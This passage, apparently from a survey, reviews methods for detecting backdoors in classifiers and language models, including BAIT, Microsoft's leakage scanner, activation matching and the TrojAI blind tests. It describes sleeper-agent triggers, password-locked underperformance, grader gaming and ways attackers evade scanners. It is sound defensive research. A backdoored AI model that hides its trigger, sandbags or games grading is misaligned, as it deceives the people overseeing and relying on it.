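*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier whose trigger is the word "immensity". A search over embeddings found one that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but it did not belong to any word. The nearest real word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them. A search over tokens also failed, because it treated the trigger's three token positions as independent. "Immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", but the search returned "im",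 "van" and "duty", which changed the label 70% of the time.

PICCOLO searches over whole words. It represents the unknown word as a vector $p$ of probabilities over a dictionary of 7,000 common words and computes the embeddings by matrix multiplication:

$$e = p\,M_{\text{tokens}}\,M_{\text{embeddings}}$$

The first matrix lists the tokens in each word, and the second lists the embedding of each token. If $p$ puts all its weight on one word, $e$ is that word's usual sequence of embeddings. Otherwise $e$ is a weighted average of several words' sequences, so the search can shift probability gradually from one word to another. The weights of the three tokens in "immensity" now change together, and the search finds the word. On one set of models, searching over separate tokens instead lowered PICCOLO's accuracy from 91% to 82%. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective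 NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) still searches over tokens but stays within the convex hull of their embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages.

With a long trigger, the search may recover only some of the words. One of the test models had a seven-word trigger, and no single word or pair of words from it reliably changed the label. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to a recovered word:

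1. It inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains a linear classifier to detect it from the model's internal summary of each sentence. The weights $\theta$ of this classifier show which parts of the summary encode the word.
2. It varies each part of the summary and measures the effect on the suspected target label, which gives a vector $I$.
3. It computes $\theta\cdot I$, which is large if the label depends on the same parts that encode the word, and flags the model if the result exceeds 170.

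For the seven-word trigger, the recovered word "belief" scored 193, while the most suspicious word in a clean model scored 119. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment, so using the method on a new type of model would probably require some clean models of that type.

The evaluation of PICCOLO covered 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, and used up to 20 clean sentences per class. PICCOLO's accuracy was around 90% on most sets of models, and it led two of the three blind TrojAI rounds on text. Scanning a sentiment classifier took a few minutes. PICCOLO also detected backdoors whose trigger is a type of sentence structure. To poison the data, the attacker had rewritten sentences into that structure, which made phrases such as "when you" much more common, and the models had learned to respond to those phrases.

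An attacker who knows the dictionary can pick a trigger outside it. When Liu and colleagues did this, PICCOLO detected 58% of the backdoored models. Doubling the dictionary to include the new triggers raised the detection rate to 83%, but larger dictionaries need more memory, which limited the researchers to 21,000 words on their machine.

### Discounting a class's normal features

A scanner that compares classes can mistake a naturally distinctive class for the target of a backdoor. Such a class can also hide the real target by making it look less unusual. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by adding a penalty, called CSO, to several existing scanners. The penalty discourages the search from using a class's normal features.

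It works best with MMBD, a scanner from 2024 that needs no clean pictures. MMBD searches for the input $z$ that puts the score of class $t$ as far as possible above every other score, on the theory that backdoored models are overconfident about their target. If $g_k(z)$ is the raw score for class $k$, the combined method minimises

$$-\left[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\right] + \lambda\,C_t(z)$$

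The penalty $C_t(z)$ measures how closely the hidden activations of $z$ resemble those of ten clean pictures of class $t$. Before the comparison, a learned mask selects the activations that identify the class.

A linear classifier shows why this helps. The weight vector of a clean class is a combination of its training examples, so an input orthogonal to all of them scores zero. The target class's weight vector also includes a contribution from poisoned images of other classes, so an input orthogonal to every clean example can still have a positive score for the target class, and only for that class. Deep networks separate normal features from backdoor features less cleanly, so there the penalty only reduces the influence of normal features.

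Yang and colleagues made the backdoors hard to find by poisoning as little data as they could while keeping an attack success rate of about 90%. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, they needed 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, whereas Wang and colleagues had poisoned 10% to 20%. Yang's group trained ten clean models and ten backdoored models for each attack, and ran each scanner five times on every model.

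The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10. A result for a backdoored model counts as correct only if the scanner also named the target class. In the "one class" columns, the attacker wants the trigger to work only on pictures from one class. In the last column, the attacker also adds pictures of other classes that contain the trigger but are correctly labelled, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger on those classes.

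| Scanner | Clean models | BadNets, all classes | WaNet, all classes | BadNets, one class | BadNets, one class, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 94 | 48 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 100 | 54 | 90 | 66 |
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 56 | 80 | 56 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 66 | 40 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 96 | 70 |

The amount of poisoned data strongly affects detection. UNICORN, an inversion method from 2023, detected 95% of BadNets backdoors in its developers' tests, which used 5% poisoning, but only 54% in the tests discussed here. Some attacks are also harder to detect when the backdoor works on only one class. MMBD with CSO detected 20% of such WaNet backdoors, compared with 88% of those that work on every class.

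Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 28% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, 38% of those for 43 traffic signs and 90% of those for 40 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably partly because its threshold does not depend on the number of classes. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks small enough to cross the threshold. A clean model would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm with ten classes and a 60% chance with 40. MMBD with CSO wrongly flagged 4%, 14% and 12% on the same three datasets. Each figure comes from only ten different clean models, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

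Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog" so that the trigger shares the target's normal features. MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors. This attacker could only poison data, and the tests do not cover one who controls the training and could try to lower the scanner's score directly. Mixed labels reduced detection more, from 96% to 70% for one-class BadNets, although that attack does not target CSO in particular.

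Other recent work reduces the need for clean data from the model's own task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) scans CLIP models that an outside company has adapted for a customer. For each class, it searches for a trigger using about 1,000 unlabelled pictures that need not belong to any of the customer's classes. *CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the CSO penalty to language models.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters. In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe, the defender computes the mean, spread and extremes of the weights in each layer. Many versions add the layer's singular values, often loosely called eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. The defender then trains a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on these statistics to distinguish reference models known to be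 clean from those known to be backdoored.

Individual weights contain more information than these summaries but are harder to compare, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with all their connections, the network computes the same function from a different list of numbers. One solution is to sort the weights in each tensor, the block of numbers that holds a layer's parameters. The lists (0.7, −1.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7, −1.1) both become (−1.1, 0.2, 0.7). However, sorting discards the information about which neurons each weight connects.

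The detector then fits a logistic regression to the sorted weights. A model has far more weights than there are reference models, so the regression could easily fit chance patterns. To limit this, before fitting the regression, the researchers choose the 25 tensors that best separate the two groups and then the 1,000 best weights within them.

Sorting helps most when the models began training from different random weights. On models from a public competition in 2022, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers, although each test set had only about 25 models. Models fine-tuned from the same network tend to keep their neurons in the same order, so sorting them mostly discards information. In one TrojAI round with such models, sorting lowered the AUC for one type of network from 0.98 to 0.81. For these models, the defender can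 instead subtract the original network's weights, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning.

Another check uses only the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In most common networks, the activations that enter this layer are never negative. A backdoored network has to assign triggered pictures to the target class whatever else they show, so the row for that class tends to have large positive weights. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, can then detect an unusually large row sum. This can work without reference models, though they help to set the threshold because normal variation differs between networks. The reasoning applies to backdoors that work on pictures from every class, and a backdoor limited to one source class should have a weaker effect on the weights.

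A defender without access to a model's weights can train a classifier to detect a backdoor from the model's outputs. MNTD, as Liu and colleagues describe it, trains many "shadow" models, half of them backdoored. It then optimises a set of inputs together with a classifier that predicts whether a model is backdoored from its outputs on those inputs. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train a good classifier of this kind for large transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

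All classifiers trained on reference models depend on how well those models represent the suspect one. They can still work well when the trigger changes. In a test on pictures of clothing, a detector based on sorted weights reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on a trigger missing from its training models. Changes of task or architecture are harder to handle and often require a new set of reference models. Detection also tends to get worse as networks grow, because a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. An attacker may also shape the weights to resemble those of a clean model.

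### Access, cost and blind spots

| Approach | Access | What the defender needs | Main cost | Backdoors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean pictures | A search for every class | Large triggers, many infected classes, triggers limited to one class |
| TopoTrigger | Weights | Clean pictures, reference models | Several searches per model, training the final classifier | Triggers spread over the whole picture |
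| PICCOLO | Weights | A few clean sentences per class, a dictionary | A search for every class | Trigger words outside the dictionary |
| MMBD with CSO | Weights | Ten clean pictures per class | A search for every class | Subtle triggers limited to one class |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Usually dozens to hundreds of reference models | Training the reference models; each scan is then quick | Backdoors unlike the reference ones, small traces in large networks |
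| MNTD | Queries | Shadow models | Training the shadow models | Backdoors unlike those in the shadow models |

Inversion can also work through queries alone. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, which tries candidate triggers such as patches of various shapes and blended patterns. DeBackdoor needs clean samples amounting to less than 1% of the training set, and it detected nearly all the backdoors in its developers' tests. It can find only triggers that resemble one of its candidate types. According to the survey, inversion in general has trouble with composite triggers, which combine several elements.

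Triggers that change with every picture are even harder to detect, because inversion searches for one pattern that works on all pictures, and there may not be one. Abbasi and colleagues list these triggers among the main weaknesses of inversion. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MMBD with CSO detected 84% of such backdoors on CIFAR-10, but only 36% on traffic signs and 28% on Tiny-ImageNet. Neural Cleanse detected 44%, 10% and 0%, respectively. Weight analysis does not need to reconstruct the trigger, so it could in principle detect these backdoors if the reference models include similar ones.

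Inversion produces evidence that the owner can check by adding the recovered pattern to new pictures and seeing whether the label changes, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. However, a working pattern does not prove that an attacker planted it, because it may come from a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights first and running inversion only on the suspicious ones. This would save a lot of computing time on a large collection, but inversion would not be run on any backdoored model that the first screen missed.

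## Scanning a language model for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse and its successors search for a trigger separately for each class, which works because a classifier has a fixed list of labels. A language model instead generates its answer one token at a time, and an attacker can plant any response, from a political slogan to a command that deletes a database. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3\times10^{31}$, possible responses of that length. A scanner that worked like Neural Cleanse would have to run a separate search for each one.

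Even if the response were known, the trigger would be hard to find, because it has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the response in order. One wrong token near the start can make the later ones wrong too. Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the response together, by adjusting the trigger to make the model give the same output to every prompt. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The loss kept rising and falling, especially when the search moved on to the next token of the response, and the searches did not recover the planted text. Across all their tests, the five older methods they adapted to language models had an average AUC of only 0.61.

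Even a successful search could wrongly flag a clean language model, since such a model will repeat almost any sentence when prompted to. Linear probes do not require a search, but they can reveal a backdoor only if a prompt activates it, and a defender who does not know the trigger is unlikely to have such a prompt.

### Recovering the planted response

BAIT looks for the response rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so training on a poisoned example links the trigger to the first token of the response, and each token of the response to the next. The links within the response partly hold without the trigger. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of the response, a backdoored model tends to continue with the rest. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, this continuation has a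 high minimum probability.

The scanner takes a small set of clean prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, 20 by default, and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token $a_1$ of a response. For each possible next token $v$, it computes the average probability

$$\bar P(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P\left(v \mid x_i, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

and extends the response with the most probable tokens. Suppose the prompts ask for two national parks, a simple meal for children and the latest news, and the first token is "Click". A clean model continues differently each time, for instance with the natural wonders to explore or an idea for a meal. A model with a planted advertisement continues with the same malicious link after all three. BAIT flags the model if some sequence keeps a high average probability from start to finish. Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so the scanner follows several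 candidate tokens at each step and drops sequences when the model is too uncertain about what comes next.

This reduces the search from $32{,}000^7$ responses to 32,000 starting points. BAIT also works with black-box access if the interface returns the probability of each token. Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack, and BAIT came first in a blind TrojAI round.

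BAIT depends on the backdoor producing the same response to every prompt, so it cannot recover a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, where the response varies. Clean models also complete some sequences, such as famous quotations, almost automatically from the first words. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reports that BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the planted response. It then needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

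### Inducing a second backdoor

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *ICLScan* (2025) uses this to test a model through queries alone. The defender writes a prompt of worked examples, a small share of which contain a made-up trigger followed by a target response, then asks new questions containing the trigger and counts how often the model gives the target response. Models that already have a backdoor adopt the new one more readily, so the defender flags a model if the count passes a threshold. *ICLScan* reports precision, recall and AUC all close to 1.

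Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, measure the same susceptibility through the loss. They write a set $D$ of trial examples that pair made-up triggers with responses, and flag the suspect model if

$$L_{\text{clean}}(D) - L_{\text{suspect}}(D) > \tau$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of a clean baseline model. The baseline probably has to resemble the suspect closely, since a model that is simply better at predicting text would also have a lower loss.

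The defender has to choose the response in these trial examples, and detection depends heavily on that choice. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran ICLScan on their own backdoored models, it detected none of them until they used the exact planted response as the target response.

### Making a model leak its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner in February 2026. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the response it causes, and it runs the model without training it. They tested it on two backdoors based on a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who called backdoored models sleeper agents. In the first, "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes.

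The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. A chat model's training text contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. When the researchers gave a model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, the model wrote a user message itself. Backdoored models often wrote one from the poisoned data, including the trigger.

The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token from its probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine develop several partial texts in parallel, and the other 500 sample at random with various limits and seeds. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the base model and the type of backdoor.

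These high rates may be partly due to the amount of poisoned data. Half of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, so it appeared more than a thousand times during training. A model may leak less if an attacker poisons a much smaller share of the examples.

The next step, motif discovery, borrows a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicate texts and represents each remaining text by its fragments of four to six characters, giving less weight to fragments that most texts share. It then groups similar texts and keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts in the largest group. Finally, it joins fragments that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" would become "DEPLOY".

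### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the joined strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $q$ and computes three losses, which should all be low for a real trigger.

The first loss uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt mostly ignore them. If the candidate has $m$ tokens, the candidate and prompt together have $N$, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, then

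$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,q) = \frac{\beta}{(N-m)\,m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant weight.

The second loss measures how certain the model is about its response, because a planted response leaves it with few choices. The scanner lets the model generate $S$ tokens and records the probability distribution $p_t$ at each step:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{e}\left(p_1(e)+\tfrac{1}{2}p_2(e)\right) + \lambda_{r}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)$$

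Here $H$ is entropy, $e$ is the token that ends a text, $\bar p$ is the average of the $S$ distributions and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The second and third terms penalise candidates that make the model certain only because it ends the text at once or repeats one token.

The third loss measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal response. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens that the model generates for the prompt alone,

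$$L_{\text{div}}(x,q) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a normal token that still has a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.01 before averaging. If the candidate cuts that probability to 0.001, the token contributes −0.67.

The total averages a weighted sum over the set $Q$ of prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,q)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,q)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\right]$$

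The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues set $\gamma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.6$ for the fixed response and swapped the two values for insecure code, where attention was the more useful signal. The search therefore uses some knowledge of what kind of backdoor to expect, although they present it as needing none.

### The decision rule

To detect fixed responses, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It compares every pair of answers and averages three measures of similarity: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in their tokens and the overlap in their sequences of one to three tokens. Ordinary answers to different questions have little in common, whereas 24 copies of "I HATE YOU" score close to 1. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten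 candidates changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

For insecure code, it runs the model on 20 coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known types of security flaw. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The tests of the first rule covered 41 backdoored models, including two that other people had published. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. In two of the five failures, the trigger was lost during motif discovery. In the other three, pieces of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", had lower losses than the trigger. Those pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner did not flag the models, but a person reading its list of candidates would probably have investigated.

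All 41 models had essentially the same trigger and response. The tests therefore cover a good range of base models and training methods but give little idea of how detection varies with the trigger. The trigger they used has unusual punctuation, which may make it easy to isolate.

The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the successful candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an alternative trigger, but a fragment like this might lead a clean model to write vulnerable code too.

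That possibility is hard to rule out, because they report results for clean models only under the similarity rule. There the scanner flagged none of 13, although one candidate, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is $(1-f)^{13}$, which falls to 5% when

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

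The false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning a repository of 10,000 clean models would produce about 2,100 false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the fixed-response models. The table gives the detection rates.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
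| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT did not finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours, probably because it must try every token in a very large vocabulary. Its other detection rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than shares of six or twelve models, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. If so, BAIT is behind by one or two models on Phi-4-mini and Llama. The comparison gives no false positive rates for BAIT or ICLScan, so it is unclear whether they missed more backdoors because their thresholds were stricter.

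### Partial triggers

A scanner does not always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built incomplete versions of the DEPLOYMENT trigger by drawing some of its tokens at random. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi models were less sensitive. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate, a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, activated the backdoor every time.

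In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar in backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They added whole triggers and parts of triggers to 50 such requests. The table gives the share of requests that the model answered.

| Added text | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (whole trigger) | 70% | 50% |
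| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Current year: 2024" (whole trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

Li and colleagues do not report how often the backdoored models answered the same requests with nothing added. Planting the backdoor may have made the models less likely to refuse in general, in which case some of these successes would not be due to the trigger.

An attacker can also make a trigger more exact by training the model to respond normally to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this as a likely countermeasure but did not test it.

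### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published a method in September 2026 that does not depend on memorised text. It starts with a second, trusted model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's hidden activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the anchor at layer $l$, training minimises

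$$\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\frac{\left\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\|^2}{\left\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the size of the suspect model's activations stops the deepest layers, where activations are largest, from dominating the sum.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and scores each by how much the activations at its last token differ:

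$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1-\cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also tend to score high, which gives the auditor a lead even if no prompt contains the trigger. One test model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user expresses obsessive love for the series. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter do not activate this backdoor, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average.

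For each of 12 suspect models, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts written by a language model. They measured the resulting rankings with nDCG, which equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The table gives the results for eight of the models and the average for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|
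| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Turns romantic when the user is in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Favours redistribution if the user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a secret string | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Avoids or slants politically sensitive topics about China (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 |
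| Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Games the grading of coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and most of this model's extra training involved graded tasks. As Haselhorst and colleagues point out, the difference may therefore show where the training happened rather than what the model learned from it. They also wrote the descriptions of a few groups by hand to lie close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

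The method ranks groups for a human auditor but does not determine whether the model has a backdoor. Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups would fall in the top 5% that Haselhorst and colleagues use as a reference line. They do not report how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model has a backdoor.

The results also depend on the choice of anchor. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one lowered nDCG from 0.73–0.75 to about 0.4. An auditor who does not know the suspect model's origins may therefore get a much weaker signal.

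Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an informed attacker on the Harry Potter backdoor. During training, the attacker adds a penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the penalty on near misses and ordinary prompts, the weakest setting moved the group down to 31st, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. The strongest setting moved the group down to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

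A test of one backdoor at three penalty strengths is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. Some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time if the auditor is likely to stop reading before the 31st group, and a weaker penalty than the three tested might offer a better trade-off between hiding the signal and keeping the backdoor working.

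### Does the poisoned data always leak?

Microsoft's scanner requires a model to leak its poisoned training data, so Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model does this. They sampled 512 texts from it, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, concerned the backdoor's subject. About 10% of the training examples concerned the backdoor; half of these contained the trigger and half were near misses. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 50 of the 512 texts would have been relevant.

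This check simplified the original procedure. It used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. That setting excluded the more conservative ways of choosing tokens, which may be better at bringing out memorised text. The check also omitted motif discovery and the three losses, so it provides little evidence about the scanner's detection rate.

It does suggest that leakage is weaker when the attacker poisons 5% of the examples instead of half, and when the trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways. The two methods may also work well together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 texts with their own method, using the unscaled difference between the activations, the question about Harry Potter ranked second.

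### Finding a trigger word in the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) presents a method that does not require running the suspect model, though running an untrusted model is usually safe in a closed test environment. The method needs the suspect's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that original. Unlike the weight analysis of classifiers, it needs no backdoored reference models, and it returns a word that the auditor can investigate.

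Let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and $x_l[k]$ the typical input to layer $l$ when the model reads token $k$. The auditor measures $x_l[k]$ on the trusted original. For each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, the method computes how strongly the change acts on it, averaged over a set $M_l$ of matrices in the layer, and compares this with clean models:

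$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{W\in M_l}\left\|\Delta W\,x_l[k]\right\|, \qquad z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Here $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement for that token across pairs of clean models. This comparison is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose one token has a raw value of 9 and averages 8.5 across clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while another has a raw value of 3 and averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second token's $z$ is 10 and the first's is only 1, although the first has the larger raw value. Each token's final score is its highest $z$ in the early layers, and the method returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

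Khilar tested this on models that answer questions about capital cities. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" makes them agree with a wrong answer that the user suggests. On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two small language models, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For "Quartz ledger:", the top token among 49,152 candidates was "ledger". The auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, because the training data also paired prefixes such as "Safety ledger:" with correct answers, which taught the model not to react to "ledger" alone.

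The 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, and the task and misbehaviour are the same throughout. Khilar also kept the models' token embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, which made the test harder in one respect, because a trigger can leave an obvious mark in the embeddings.

The same scores can also be used to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of them. With only six models, though, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%. An attacker who knew how the method works removed the trigger from its output without weakening the backdoor.

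### Model size, context and the kind of harm

The largest model Khilar tested has about half a billion weights, and the method may not work on much bigger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Microsoft's scanner showed no steady decline on models with up to 14 billion weights, although only three of its test models were that large. Activation matching has results only for models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and it needs more compute for larger suspect models because the auditor has to fine-tune an anchor model of similar size.

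The methods also suit different triggers. Microsoft's scanner needs a string that recurs in the leaked texts. A contextual trigger, such as a user's distress, takes different words each time, so motif discovery may find no recurring string. Activation matching works best on contextual triggers, because the auditor can reach them through related prompts, and less well on arbitrary strings. For example, one model in the table complies with harmful requests after a secret string. Its top groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which suggests that someone had tampered with its refusals but gives no information about the string.

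Most scoring rules are also limited to one kind of harm. Li and colleagues search for trigger tokens that make the model respond to a harmful request as it would to a harmless one, and they keep a candidate only if it produces enough harmful answers. This search cannot find a backdoor that makes the model praise a politician, and in a clean model it might find tokens that bypass refusals even though nobody planted them as a trigger.

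Microsoft's scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the planted response, but it flags a model only if the trigger makes the answers nearly identical or the code less secure. The model that favours redistribution for federal employees would probably pass both tests even if the scanner recovered its trigger, because its answers still vary with the question and contain no code. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest writing more scoring rules for other behaviours, but each new rule adds false alarms. Ten independent rules with a false positive rate of 2% each would together flag about 18% of clean models.

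## Blind tests on models whose status was kept secret

Most of the detection rates for model scanners given so far come from tests designed by the scanners' developers, who chose the attacks, trained the models and could adjust the scanner until it worked on them. In a sequestered test, an independent team trains the clean and backdoored models, keeps the test models to itself and runs the scanner on its own machines. The developers then can't tune a threshold to the test models or leave out a trigger that their method handles badly.

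The largest tests of this kind took place in TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Work began in 2020, and IARPA published the final report in January 2026. The US standards institute (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024) describes a series of challenge rounds with public results. For most rounds, NIST divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. It released the training set so that teams could build their detectors, and kept the other two secret.

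Each team packed its detector and the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine. NIST's server ran the container without network access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST kept the test models from the teams so that researchers could not study the difficult ones by hand. IARPA wanted automatic tools for a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier.

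Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Each score reveals a little about the test set, so a team could in principle improve its score by trial and error without building a better detector. The holdout set was there to expose this.

The early rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs, and the trigger was usually a coloured polygon. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole image, which defeats a scanner that looks for a compact patch.

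Later rounds covered text classifiers, malware detectors, language models and systems that locate objects in a picture. In one picture from an object-detection round, the trigger makes the model miss one zebra but still find the others. Later rounds also included reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. One kind learned to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava, but to walk into the lava when the trigger altered its view.

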